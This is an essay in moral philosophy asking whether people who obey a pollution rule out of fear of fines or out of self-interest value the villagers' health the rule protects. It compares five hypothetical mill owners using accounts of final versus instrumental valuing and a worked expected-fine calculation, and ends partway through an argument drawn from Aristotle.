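# Does complying out of fear or self-interest count as valuing the good it serves?

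## The question and five people who obey the same rule

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whatever the motive. Drivers slow down near a school because a camera would catch them, cooks scrub the kitchen because an inspector may call, and some believers keep the commandments because they dread hell. Rules like these usually serve some good, such as children's safety or diners' health. The question is whether people who comply out of fear or self-interest value that good, and if so, in what sense.

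The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* notes that, since at least the second book of Plato's *Republic*, philosophers have argued over a closely related question, whether people who benefit others act from self-interest. Medieval theologians asked about the fear of God, legal theorists have asked about citizens who obey the law only to stay out of court, and psychologists have tested how rewards and penalties affect people's motives.

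### Five mill owners

Suppose a law forbids the mills along a river from putting waste in the water, to protect the health of villagers who drink from it downstream. A mill owner who breaks the law pays a fine. The fine is a sanction, meaning a penalty for breaking a rule. A neighbour's scorn is also a sanction, and so is damnation for a believer.

Five owners obey the rule for different reasons. The fearful owner obeys only because she fears the fine. The drinker drinks from the same river and does not want to poison herself. The employer needs healthy villagers because they work in her mill. The benevolent owner cares about the villagers for their own sake. The dutiful owner keeps her waste out of the river because she thinks it right. All five hold back the same waste, and the villagers' water is equally clean in each case.

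Real mills come fairly close to this. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and found that all of them generally kept within their permits. At the nine mills where the researchers could compare discharges with the legal limit, organic water pollution averaged 38 per cent of what the permit allowed. But the managers gave very different accounts of their decisions. The researchers sorted managements into five types, ranging from "Environmental Laggards", who comply only to avoid costly enforcement, to "True Believers". The types in between include "Reluctant Compliers", who feel no moral pull to comply and will take short cuts unless inspectors watch them closely, and "Environmental Strategists", who do more than the law asks because they expect a good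 reputation to be profitable.

These types rank managements by commitment, judged by both attitudes and actions, whereas the five owners differ in their motives. A Strategist may care no more about the people downstream than a Laggard does, and may simply take a longer view of profit. The fearful owner also has real counterparts. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries for *Motivating Management* and found that the general background of sustained inspection and enforcement put pressure on firms, and far more on small and medium-sized ones than on large ones.

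### Ends, means and by-products

*Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002), written as advice to an imaginary mayor, supplies most of the vocabulary that the example needs. In the paper, a motive is a force directed at a goal, and it arises when a person sees a threat or opportunity related to something she values. Her ultimate goal is the state she is seeking at the time. It need not be her most important goal, and can be something as modest as a bicycle path. An instrumental goal is a means to an ultimate one. Anything else the pursuit brings about is an unintended consequence, or by-product, even if she foresees and welcomes it.

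The bicycle path illustrates all three. For a resident who simply wants somewhere to ride, the path is an ultimate goal. For a business executive who backs it to improve his public image, it is an instrumental goal, and he will probably lose interest if he finds a cheaper way to do that. Commuters who help build it to get a safe, cheap ride to work also cut the town's petrol use and pollution, though that was not their aim.

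People form instrumental desires through practical reasoning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person wants an espresso, believes that the bar on Main Street makes the best one, and so wants to go to Main Street. In the same way, the fearful owner wants to keep her money, believes that she will be fined for dumping, and so wants her waste kept out of the river. Not every desire can arise this way, because the reasoning would then be circular or go back forever, so a person must want some things for their own sake.

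Valuing a thing in that way is valuing it for its own sake, or final valuing, whatever valuing itself consists in. Valuing a thing because it helps bring about something else one wants is valuing it as a means, or instrumental valuing. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong say "terminal" instead of "final". The psychologist Milton Rokeach drew a different distinction when he used "terminal values" for aims such as a world at peace. Batson and colleagues point out that a person can want a world at peace as an end in itself or merely as a means to her own safety.

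Clean water and the villagers' health occupy different places in the five owners' aims.

| Owner | What she is ultimately after | Clean water is | The villagers' health is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful owner | Keeping her money | a by-product | a by-product |
| Drinker | Her own health | a means | a by-product |
| Employer | Her mill's profit | a means | a means |
| Benevolent owner | The villagers' welfare, including their health | a means | an end |
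| Dutiful owner | Doing what is right | depends on why she thinks the rule right | depends on why she thinks the rule right |

For the fearful owner, even clean water is a by-product. She only needs inspectors to find no waste leaving her pipe, and she could achieve that even if another mill upstream had already fouled the river. The dutiful owner is harder to classify. She may think the rule is right because poisoned water makes people ill, in which case protecting the villagers' health is part of her aim. But if she would just as readily obey a rule that protected nobody, their health is a by-product of doing her duty.

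These are pure cases, and people's motives are usually mixed. Tenen (2022) notes in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* that a person can value the same thing both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. An employer who has grown fond of her workers does both.

### Self-interest and concern for others

Whether a person values something as a means or for its own sake is a separate question from whether her motive is selfish. The benevolent owner wants the river clean only as a means, and she would lose that reason for caring about it if the villagers had a safe well. Her motive is still unselfish, because she wants clean water for the sake of other people's health. The drinker values her own health for its own sake, and her aim is entirely self-interested.

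The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* defines the two distinctions separately. A desire is ultimate if the person wants its object as an end in itself, and instrumental if she wants it as a means to something else. A desire is egoistic if it concerns only her own benefit, and altruistic if it concerns the benefit of at least one other person. The employer's wish that the villagers stay well is therefore both altruistic and instrumental. An egoistic desire can also serve an altruistic one, as when a benevolent owner looks after her own heart so that she can go on paying for the village clinic. The entry uses "self-interested" rather than "selfish" because a person who wants a well-earned nap that harms nobody is self-interested but not selfish. The same is true of the drinker who doesn't want to be poisoned.

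Some aims are neither self-interested nor directed at anyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among them the desire to do one's moral duty and the desire to obey God's commandments, so the dutiful owner falls outside both classes. Batson and colleagues distinguish four motives by their ultimate goals: egoism (one's own welfare), altruism (the welfare of other individuals), collectivism (the welfare of a group) and principlism (upholding a moral principle). The dutiful owner acts on principlism, while the benevolent owner acts on altruism if she cares about particular villagers and on collectivism if she cares about the village as a body. The fearful owner, the drinker and the employer are all egoists, but only the employer has any use for the villagers' health. So we can't tell whether someone values the good served just from knowing that she complied out of self-interest.

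Some thinkers doubt that the benevolent owner could exist. They accept psychological egoism, the thesis that all our ultimate desires are for our own benefit. Abraham Lincoln was supposedly defending this thesis when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning, and he explained afterwards that he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Bishop Joseph Butler gave the classic reply in 1726. He argued that the pleasure of getting something often presupposes that we wanted it. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, for example, because we already have an appetite for food. Likewise, the benevolent owner may feel relieved to hear that the village children are well because she wanted them to be well. She may still have acted for the sake of the relief, but feeling it doesn't show that she did. Batson and colleagues argue that psychological research counts against egoism.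 If egoism is true after all, the answer to the main question is quick and rather bleak, since nobody ever values a stranger's health except as a means.

### Final value and intrinsic value

Suppose someone asks the benevolent owner why it is good to keep waste out of the river. She answers that the water stays clean. Asked why that is good, she says that the villagers do not fall ill, and she may add that healthy people lead happier lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a similar chain of questions to explain what it is for something to be good for its own sake. The answers eventually reach something whose goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else. It matters little here whether the owner stops at health or at happiness, because both are part of the villagers' welfare. The employer's answers continue past the villagers'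 welfare to her own finances.

Philosophers have traditionally called such value "intrinsic", but that word can also mean something narrower. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, distinguishes final value, which a thing has as an end, from the value a thing has as a means. She separately distinguishes intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself because of its internal nature, from value that comes from some other source. On her view, a thing can have final value without having intrinsic value. For example, a handsomely enamelled frying pan may be good as an end, although it owes this value to its part in our lives. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, objects that the value of such things always depends on the value of something else, so they cannot have final value and instead have sentimental value.

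That dispute is about what is valuable, whereas the question about the mill owners is about what a person values. Tucker rightly complains that some writers confuse the two. An owner might value something worthless for its own sake, and the villagers' health may be worth valuing for its own sake even if no owner values it that way.

### Three separate questions

Someone who says "She only did it to avoid the fine" may be denying any of three things: that the owner values the villagers' health at all, that she values it for its own sake, or that she deserves credit for what she did, which philosophers call moral worth. The employer values the villagers' health, and might pay for a doctor to protect it, but not for its own sake. The benevolent owner does value it for its own sake, but whether she deserves credit is disputed. Immanuel Kant held that conduct has true moral worth only when a person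 acts from duty and not from inclination, and fondness for the villagers is an inclination. By his standard, the shopkeeper who is honest because honesty pays deserves no credit, and the dutiful owner has a better claim to it than the benevolent one, even though the dutiful owner may have no attachment to anyone's health. So settling one of these three points does not settle the others.

Does motive matter if the water is equally clean? In July 2013 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked nearly the same question about a person who behaves well only for fear of divine punishment. Pogge (2013) replied that "Is it moral?" can be a question about the conduct or about the person. He thought that nobody can fault what this person does, but that one can arguably fault the person for caring nothing about what other people need or are entitled to. He asked the reader to compare living with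 someone who cares about you with living with someone who behaves the same way for fear of losing the benefits of your mother's fortune. He also imagined a world in which people show one another consideration only out of selfish concern for reward and punishment. He added that if right conduct were all that mattered, robots could produce it more reliably than human beings.

The comparison between companions is persuasive partly because people want companions who care about them. Villagers who have never met the mill owner may want nothing from her except clean water. Pogge's imagined world does include strangers, but it will move only readers who already feel that such a world lacks something. There is also a practical reason to care about motives that does not depend on that feeling. Different motives produce the same results only as long as circumstances stay the same. Batson and colleagues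 describe a student who volunteers at a nursing home to put community service on her résumé. They observe that she is unlikely to last, since she has reached her goal the first time she walks into the building.

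## What it takes to value something

Wanting something for its own sake may not be enough for valuing it. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing good in his opponent's injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. If someone can want something without valuing it, then the benevolent owner's wish that the villagers stay healthy doesn't yet show that she values their health. Philosophers disagree about what more valuing requires.

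### What a person would defend

Watson divides a person's mind into two systems that mostly overlap. The motivational system consists of whatever moves the person to act. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. Her values are the aims and principles she would defend as part of a good life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. Watson admits that few people have a worked-out plan for such a life, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

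On this view, valuing differs from mere wanting in where the want comes from. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating or because she wants to be well nourished. Hunger makes her want food whatever she thinks of eating. Fear works similarly, since it is partly a spontaneous urge to get away from something. A mill owner might panic at every letter from the inspectorate and shut off her outflow, even when she knows the letter is only a receipt. Her conduct wouldn't express anything she values. The fearful owner is calmer than this. She obeys because she judges that her money is worth keeping, so her money is what she values.

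Upbringing can also produce wants that are not values. Watson describes a man who learned to shrink from divorce and still does, although he sees no reason to stay married. Similarly, a mill owner whose parents scolded her for dirtying the stream might feel guilty at the thought of dumping waste but see no point in the rule against it. By Watson's standard, clean water is not one of her values, even if guilt reliably stops her from dumping.

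His account also explains how people can value what they give up. He contrasts two men who abstain from sex. The first has chosen celibacy as the more fulfilling life, but he still sees something good in sex and so counts its absence as a loss. The second thinks his desires are the work of the devil, so he sees no loss in abstaining. Similarly, an owner who values the villagers' health might release waste in an emergency to stop a fire, but she would still count the harm to them as a loss. The fearful owner would see no loss in releasing the waste if the government waived the fine.

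### Wanting to want

David Lewis held that a person values something if and only if she desires to desire it, as Jahn and Beck (2023) report in *Do you believe in Deep Down?* A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes that he didn't therefore desires them without valuing them.

The definition does not mention value. Lewis needed this because he wanted to explain value in terms of valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value* (online edition 2009), he proposes that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. If valuing a thing just meant believing that it is a value, this explanation would be circular.

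But people can want to want things for odd reasons. Harry Frankfurt, whose work on desires about desires Lewis drew on, described a man who is curious about what addiction feels like. The man wants to want heroin, though he doesn't want to act on that desire. It would be strange to say he values heroin. Lewis's definition could exclude him by counting only people who want the desire for its own sake, since he wants it only for what he would learn. The same change would exclude an employer who wishes she cared about her workers because she has read that caring owners keep their workers longer.

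Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes a desire truly a person's own. He thought a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her to act and has no further desire opposing that wish. Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire. Someone torn between two desires doesn't settle the matter by acquiring a third, because she may not care which of them prevails. He thinks people usually start by asking which course of action is worth pursuing, and only then form desires about their desires. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson (1982) adds that indoctrinated people, such as the conditioned citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, might have the desires about their desires that Frankfurt requires. He concedes that this objection applies equally to his own account.

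Lewis's definition also has trouble with people who wish they were less kind. Suppose the benevolent owner comes to think softness is bad for business and wishes her concern for the villagers would go away. On his definition, she doesn't value their health, even if worry about it keeps her awake at night. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that when a person rejects her desire to do something good, others tend to regard that desire as part of her true self. However, the blog suggests that people tend to treat whatever is good about a thing as its essence, even with a muddled academic paper. Their judgments about the true self may therefore reflect their approval of kindness more than any view about valuing.

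Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, argue that a desire or belief is a person's own if it is robust, meaning that it stays stable in the face of experience, new information and reflection. Harmful desires can be robust too. They describe an alcoholic who sincerely wishes that her desire to drink would not move her. They think this desire may still be central to who she is, and that she could disown it only by being disingenuous. The fearful owner's wish to keep her waste out of the river would disappear if inspections stopped, but her wish to keep her money would last, so by this test only the wish to keep her money is her own.

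Another way to bring in time is to look at a person's policies. Michael Bratman holds that someone values a thing when she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire as giving her a justifying end when she deliberates. Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether she could have such a policy while believing that the desire gives her no real reason. Suppose an insurer requires a mill owner to consider the villagers' health in every decision, and she does so faithfully while thinking it nonsense. Her policy would be a kind of pretence. If she can have the policy only when she believes in the reason, the belief seems to explain why she counts as valuing the thing.

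Frankfurt denied that his account of owning a desire explains valuing. He later turned to caring. A person who cares about something ties her well-being to it over time, so she stands to lose when it is harmed. This describes the benevolent owner well, and it excludes someone who feels a brief pang about a sick child and then forgets. But a lifelong gambler may care about racing in this way while thinking it worthless. Anyone who denies that he values racing must add a further condition, and an obvious one is a belief about what is worth caring about.

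### Believing a thing valuable

*Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) quotes the boldest version of this idea, Michael Smith's claim that "valuing is believing valuable". For Smith, believing a thing valuable means believing that we have a normative reason, a consideration that really counts in favour, to act in certain ways towards it. T. M. Scanlon holds the related view that calling something valuable means claiming that other people have reason to value it, as you do.

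Smith's best argument starts from the fact that people weigh up their options in order to act (*Dispositional Theories of Value*, 1989, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston). If an owner judged that mending a leaking pipe would be desirable, it would be very odd for her to add that she didn't care whether her actions were desirable. A separate desire to do desirable things wouldn't explain how her judgement motivates her, because some further judgement would have to bring about that desire, and the same question would arise again. Smith concludes that the judgement itself normally brings some motivation with it.

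The obvious counterexample is someone who makes the judgement and feels nothing. Michael Stocker noted that people who are exhausted, ill or in despair may see all the good they could do and have no will to do it. Smith replies that such states interfere with a connection between judgement and motivation that holds in a perfectly rational person. A separate question is whether reason can also fault what people want for its own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his earlier answer was wrong.

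He also separates recognising a norm from embracing it. You may know that etiquette requires you to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and have no wish to do so. Likewise, the fearful owner may know the pollution law by heart without embracing it. A person can know what a rule requires without believing there is any reason to follow it except to avoid the penalty.

Even a sincere belief that something is valuable may fall short of valuing it. Kubala cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of a person who judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable but isn't emotionally invested in them. He thinks such cases are common and need not be irrational. Valuing takes feeling and effort, so a person can value only so many things, though she can judge any number of things valuable. Watson wrote in 1987 that his earlier work had confused valuing with judging good. So the fearful owner might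 sincerely say that the villagers' health is precious and still not value it.

### Emotions and the sense that they fit

Samuel Scheffler's account includes the feelings that the belief accounts leave out. On his view, valuing something other than as a means involves at least four things:

1. a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. a tendency to feel various emotions about it, depending on how things go;
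3. a tendency to experience those emotions as merited;
4. a readiness to treat certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

Kubala illustrates the list with opera. Someone who values going to the opera believes it is worth doing. She is thrilled by the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She isn't embarrassed by these feelings, and she gives opera some priority when she plans her time. The main argument for the account is that a person who is completely indifferent to whether a thing flourishes or perishes doesn't seem to value it, whatever she believes. A benevolent owner would be upset by an outbreak of fever in the village, think it right to be upset, and take the outbreak as a reason to help.

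Kubala accepts most of this but argues that the first item is unnecessary. His counterexample is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs. He is disappointed when Germany loses the final, and he thinks his disappointment is fitting, but he still denies that football is a worthy pursuit. He may value only the excitement of the tournament, which we could check by seeing whether he keeps watching afterwards. But Kubala thinks someone like Rafael can value football itself, just as a person can value a trashy television show that she calls worthless. He adds that we shouldn't credit such people with a hidden belief in the thing's worth, because our only evidence for it would be their feelings and conduct.

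The example is less decisive than it looks. If Rafael thinks that Germany's defeat merits disappointment, he seems to concede that something worth having was lost. Kubala replies that people can find an emotion fitting even when they think its object is bad, as with sadness at the end of a friendship. But the end of a friendship merits sadness because the friendship was good. A stubborn fan may not have noticed what his feelings commit him to. The case that someone can believe a thing is good without valuing it is stronger, since almost everyone can think of worthy things that don't move them.

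More recently, Rossi and others have rejected accounts of valuing based on desire, belief, care or a combination of these, and proposed that to value something is to have a particular sentiment towards it. Philosophers usually use "sentiment" to mean a lasting emotional attitude, such as love or respect, rather than a passing emotion. Since there are many types of sentiment, there are equally many ways of valuing. This suits the example of the mill owners, because the benevolent owner might love the villagers while the dutiful owner respects them. But hatred also seems to be a lasting sentiment, so the account needs to specify which sentiments amount to valuing. It also seems to exclude a weary doctor who no longer feels anything for her patients but works for their recovery every day because she is convinced that it matters.

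### Patterns and underlying states

The doctor is hard to classify partly because the accounts leave open what sort of thing valuing is. Jahn and Beck distinguish two answers. On a surface account, to value something is to have, to a sufficient degree, the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. These are tendencies to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways under certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. On a layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. That state normally helps to cause the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but aren't what valuing consists in.

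Their main example is Barak, who is in a relationship with Abby. At first he works hard to resolve their quarrels, shares her joys and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. On both accounts, he values the relationship. Then trouble at work, lost friends and poor health wear him down. He starts to forget Abby's needs and responds less to her news, but he still makes some effort and tells her that the relationship matters to him. On the layer account, he probably still values it. On the surface account, this is unclear because he may not have kept enough of the pattern. Finally, Barak becomes severely depressed and loses nearly all of the dispositions, but he still sincerely says that he values the relationship. The surface account implies that he no longer does, while a defender of the layer account can take his word as evidence that the underlying state survives.

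One might object that depression only masks Barak's dispositions, which would show again if he recovered. Jahn and Beck reply that being disposed to consider Abby's needs is different from being disposed to consider them when not depressed, and that Barak lacks the first disposition. But they admit that people may disagree about which disposition matters for valuing. Someone who thinks the second matters can hold a surface account and still say that Barak values the relationship.

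Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts, and they leave open that both may be right for different purposes. A layer account could explain people's actions more deeply. A surface account lets us know what to expect of people in everyday life, and it encourages them to examine how they live instead of trusting what they say about themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes this practical view. In his blog post *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), he argues that valuing one thing over another means living in a particular way, and that believing it more valuable involves living in almost the same way. If so, many people who seem to believe in a thing's worth without valuing it only half believe in it.

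Most of the earlier proposals could be either layer accounts or surface accounts. Lewis and Smith each define valuing as a single desire or belief, which fits most naturally with a layer account. But if having a belief means living in a certain way, Smith's definition becomes a surface account. Scheffler's list includes both a belief and several dispositions, and Jahn and Beck show that one can read it either way.

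### The five owners again

The table shows what each proposal implies about whether the mill owners value the villagers' health for its own sake. Scheffler meant his list to cover only this kind of valuing. Valuing something as a means needs a separate account, such as Tenen's.

| What valuing is | Fearful owner and drinker | Employer | Benevolent owner | Dutiful owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to want | Only if she wishes she cared | Only if she wishes she cared, and not for profit | Yes, unless she wishes she didn't care | Only if she wants to care about their health |
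| Believing there is reason | Only if she sees reason to protect them for their own sake | Only if she sees a reason besides profit | Yes, unless she thinks her concern groundless | Yes, if their health is why she thinks the rule right |
| What one would defend | Only if she would defend their health as an end | Only if she would defend it apart from profit | Yes, unless she disowns her concern | Yes, if their health is part of her principle |
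| Caring | No | No | Yes, if it lasts | Only if she cares about them as well as her duty |
| Scheffler's combination | No | No | Yes, if she also thinks their health valuable and her feelings merited | Only if she has the feelings too |
| A sentiment | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, if she respects them |

The proposals agree that a fearful owner who never thinks about the villagers doesn't value their health, and that a benevolent owner who is at peace with her concern and thinks it well founded does. They disagree when an owner's convictions don't match her feelings. Suppose a fearful owner believes that the villagers' health matters a great deal, but only the fine ever moves her. Smith's definition implies that she values their health and is failing to respond rationally to her own belief. Watson would doubt that she really holds the value, since he thinks an evaluation that never inclines a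 person to act is not truly hers. On Lewis's definition, it depends on whether she wishes their health moved her. On Scheffler's account, she doesn't value their health. Smith's verdict seems the least plausible, since a villager who learned the whole story would probably say that the owner knows their health matters but doesn't value it.

The employer is difficult for a different reason, since she seems to have all four items on Scheffler's list. She thinks it good that the villagers are healthy, worries when they fall ill, finds her worry sensible, and treats their illness as a reason to pay for a doctor. But Kubala observes that when we value something only as a means, we would give it up without a sense of loss if we could get the same benefits elsewhere. If machines could replace her workers, the employer's worry would stop. So having all four items isn't enough, because it also matters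 what they depend on. *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur of them?* (2025) similarly argues that the beliefs, motives and feelings in "thick valuing", the kind that makes us who we are, don't merely occur together.

On a surface account, valuing depends on how a person lives, and in Jahn and Beck's version it takes many dispositions. The fearful owner has one of them, since she keeps her waste out of the river. The others show up in different situations. An owner who values the villagers' health will be sorry to hear of a fever that has nothing to do with her mill, and she will think about their wells when she chooses a site for a new warehouse, even if no law covers wells. The fearful owner does neither. The account also allows for lapses, so an owner who once lets some waste through on a bad day may still value the villagers' health. On a layer account,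 the fearful owner's compliance is at most evidence of an underlying state, and fear of the fine explains the same conduct without that state.

Suppose the benevolent owner falls into a depression like Barak's. She stops asking after the villagers, and news of illness no longer affects her. She still holds back her waste, and her mill's discharge records look the same as before, but she now does it only because a fine would be one more thing to deal with. Surface and layer accounts may differ on whether she still values the villagers' health.

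## Valuing a good as a means and serving it as a by-product

The employer wants healthy villagers for the sake of her profits, while the fearful owner and the drinker protect the villagers but have no use for their health. Tenen's account of valuing as a means helps explain this difference.

### Wanting a thing to contribute

Tenen starts with the idea that someone who values a thing for the sake of something else wants it to contribute to that other thing. Often it contributes as a cause, as when healthy workers keep a mill running. It can also contribute as a part, as when a baker values sugar for the sake of the cake.

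Tenen also requires the person to treat her desire as a reason to respond to the thing in ways typical of valuing, such as acquiring it, protecting it or being sad about its loss. Tenen describes people who go window shopping for fun and dream of using what they see, though they have no use for it or could never afford it. If the goods were destroyed, these people would be sorry that they could no longer look at them, but not that they could no longer use them. They would value the goods for the sake of using them only if they treated their desire to use them as a reason to buy them.

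Tenen argues that a person who has no desire for a thing doesn't value it as a means, even if she judges that its contribution would be good and takes this judgement as a reason. Tenen's example is a student who judges that it would be best to spend the evening studying in the library but doesn't want to. The student plans to go to a birthday party, and would avoid studying even if the party were cancelled. Tenen thinks this student may wish to value the library for the sake of the exam but doesn't value it. The same would be true of an employer who agreed with her accountant that healthy workers are good for profits but had no wish to see them healthy.

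A harder case is someone who has to put down a sick pet with a syringe. She doesn't seem to want to use the syringe, but she sees reason to, and we would naturally say she values it as a means. Tenen replies that she doesn't want to kill her pet but does want to end its misery as painlessly as possible, and that under this second description she wants to use the syringe. The reply is reasonable, but it stretches the idea of wanting. Elsewhere in the paper, Tenen treats a desire as something that keeps showing its object in a favourable light, and few pet owners see the syringe that way.

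Finally, the person need not have any of this in mind. Most people never think about the wiring in their refrigerators, but they would want to repair it if they learned it had failed. Tenen says it is enough to be disposed to have the desire and to treat it as a reason. To find out what someone values as a means now, we imagine other circumstances but hold fixed what she values for its own sake and some of her plans, such as her plan to keep using the refrigerator. So an employer who has never thought about her workers' health may still value it as a means, provided she plans to keep running the mill with them.

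A person who values something for its own sake may do all the same things for it as someone who values it as a means, but at least some of her reasons don't depend on wanting it to contribute to anything else. Love seems to complicate this distinction, because people in love want to spend time together, and so each wants the other to contribute to an evening together. Tenen suggests asking why they want the evening. They value each other as means if the only reason is that it will make them happy, and for their own sakes if part of the reason is simply who the other person is.

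The same question separates the employer from the benevolent owner. Asked why she wants the villagers to be healthy, the employer mentions her mill, while the benevolent owner talks about the villagers. The owner might add that health is part of a good life, in which case she values their health partly for the sake of a larger whole, like the sugar in the cake. But that whole is the villagers' own good. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) raises a further question, which is whether the thing we value is what our reasons are ultimately concerned with. The benevolent owner's reasons ultimately concern the villagers, on whose behalf she wants them healthy, while the employer wants them healthy on her own behalf.

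### Three marks that fail

Emotions don't reliably show whether someone values a thing for its own sake or only as a means. The philosopher Gerald Gaus held that we value a thing for its own sake if and only if we are disposed to feel positive emotions towards it, and that we value it purely as an instrument if we judge it an efficient or necessary way to get something else. Tenen gives the counterexample of a car that breaks down just after a repair. Its owner may scowl at it and slam the bonnet even though the family has another car, so her frustration seems directed at the car and not just at the lost journey. More specific emotions, such as grief, don't help either, because people value pleasures for their own sake but don't usually grieve when a pleasure ends. So the employer's worry about a sick worker doesn't prove that she values his health for its own sake.

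People can value something for its own sake and still value it conditionally, so conditionality doesn't distinguish valuing ends from valuing means. A family may treasure an heirloom for its own sake, but only if it really belonged to a grandparent. The condition can even be usefulness. A cyclist may want a bicycle to win races, and also admire it for its own sake because of the sleek design that makes it fast.

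Irreplaceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for valuing something for its own sake. On some moral theories, pleasure is good for its own sake, yet an exactly similar pleasure could replace it without loss. In Tenen's example, Candace loses a ring that her partner inherited from a grandmother. She cares about the ring only because it makes her partner happy, but no other ring would do. Likewise, a mill might depend on the only mechanic who understands its machinery. The employer would regard him as irreplaceable and watch over his health anxiously, but would still value his health only as a means.

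### By-products and the bad well

The fearful owner values her filter as a means, because she wants it to protect her money and treats this as a reason to maintain it. The drinker values clean water as a means to her own health. Both contribute to the villagers' health, but on Tenen's account they value that health as a means only if they want it to contribute to something. Neither does, so the villagers' health is only a by-product for them.

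Still, someone can value a thing that was only a by-product of what she did, because valuing is a lasting disposition that need not motivate every action that serves the thing valued. Suppose the benevolent owner had fitted her filter before anyone knew that the waste was poisonous, to stop sludge from blocking her pipe. The villagers' health would have been a by-product of that action, though she cared about it all along. To see what the owners value, we need a case in which the villagers' health is at stake but the usual reasons for holding back waste are missing.

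Suppose sewage leaks into a well on the far side of the village, and people who drink from it fall ill. The mills didn't cause the leak, no law requires their owners to do anything about it, and the leak doesn't affect the river. Suppose also that the fearful owner and the drinker hire their workers from another valley.

The benevolent owner has reason to help because people she cares about are ill, and the employer has reason to help because her workers are ill. The fearful owner faces no fine whether she helps or not, and the drinker doesn't use the well, so neither has a reason that comes from her own aims. Whether they ought to care about the sick is a separate question. The dutiful owner will help if she thinks she has a duty to protect people's health, but not if her only principle is to obey the law.

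The employer and the benevolent owner might both pay for a new well, but their reasons don't cover the same people. The benevolent owner has as much reason to help sick people who are too old to work as she has to help anyone else who is sick. The employer has reason to help them only if their illness affects her mill, for instance because their sons and daughters miss work to nurse them.

Small changes in the facts can turn a by-product into a means. If the illness is infectious, the drinker has reason to want the villagers cured. If a new law fined mill owners for every case of illness downstream, instead of for dumping waste, even the fearful owner would want the villagers to be well. Tenen doesn't work out in detail which circumstances count, but his refrigerator example suggests that being disposed to want the villagers' health under such a law doesn't mean she already values it. The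 refrigerator's wiring already serves its owner's plans, and she only has to learn of the fault. The villagers' health will serve none of the fearful mill owner's plans unless the law changes.

### Working out what the filter is worth

The fearful owner and the employer also respond to different costs. Suppose a filter costs 20,000 a year, and an owner who dumps waste risks a fine of 100,000. If she has a 30% chance of being caught in any year, her expected fine (the long-run yearly average) is 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000. This exceeds the cost of the filter, so the fearful owner complies. If the government cuts inspections and the chance falls to 10%, her expected fine falls to 10,000, and she switches the filter off. Complying saves her money only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. At a 10% chance, the government would have to raise the fine above 200,000 to make her comply again.

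This calculation assumes she cares only about the average cost. A nervous owner might keep the filter running at a 10% chance, just as people pay an insurer more than they expect to get back. That lowers her turning point, but the number of sick villagers still doesn't enter the calculation.

The villagers' health does enter the employer's reasoning. Say she employs 40 villagers, each of whom would miss 8 extra days of work a year if she dumped her waste, and each missed day costs her 100. Dumping would cost her 40 × 8 × 100 = 32,000 a year, so she would pay for the filter even without a law. If machines replaced all but 10 of the workers, the cost would fall to 8,000, and without a law she would have no reason to keep the filter.

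With the law in place, the owner who employs villagers counts both the expected fine and the cost of sickness, while the fearful owner, who employs nobody from the village, counts only the fine.

| Chance of being caught | Villagers the employer needs | Expected fine | Employer's cost of sickness | Fearful owner | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 30,000 | 32,000 | runs the filter | runs the filter |
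| 10% | 40 | 10,000 | 32,000 | stops | runs the filter |
| 10% | 15 | 10,000 | 12,000 | stops | runs the filter |
| 10% | 10 | 10,000 | 8,000 | stops | stops |

When the employer needs 15 villagers, neither the fine nor the sickness alone justifies the filter, but together they would cost her 22,000, which is enough to justify it. She then complies partly from fear and partly because she values the villagers' health as a means.

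The drinker has a cheaper option than either of them, which is to draw her drinking water from above her own waste pipe and stop filtering. The benevolent owner also considers costs, and might ask whether spending the money on a doctor would prevent more illness. But she doesn't care less about the villagers' health when inspectors stop coming or when she needs fewer workers.

### The argument from dropping the good

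The employer's behaviour after the machines arrive suggests that perhaps she never valued the villagers' health at all. Aristotle makes a similar point about friendship in *Book 8* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People who are friends because they are useful to each other tend to part when the advantage ends, he says, since what they loved was profit and not each other. Applied to the employer, the argument runs:

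1. If the villagers' health stopped paying, the employer would drop it without regret.
2. Nobody who values a thing would drop it without regret just because it stopped paying.
3. So the employer does not value the villagers' health.

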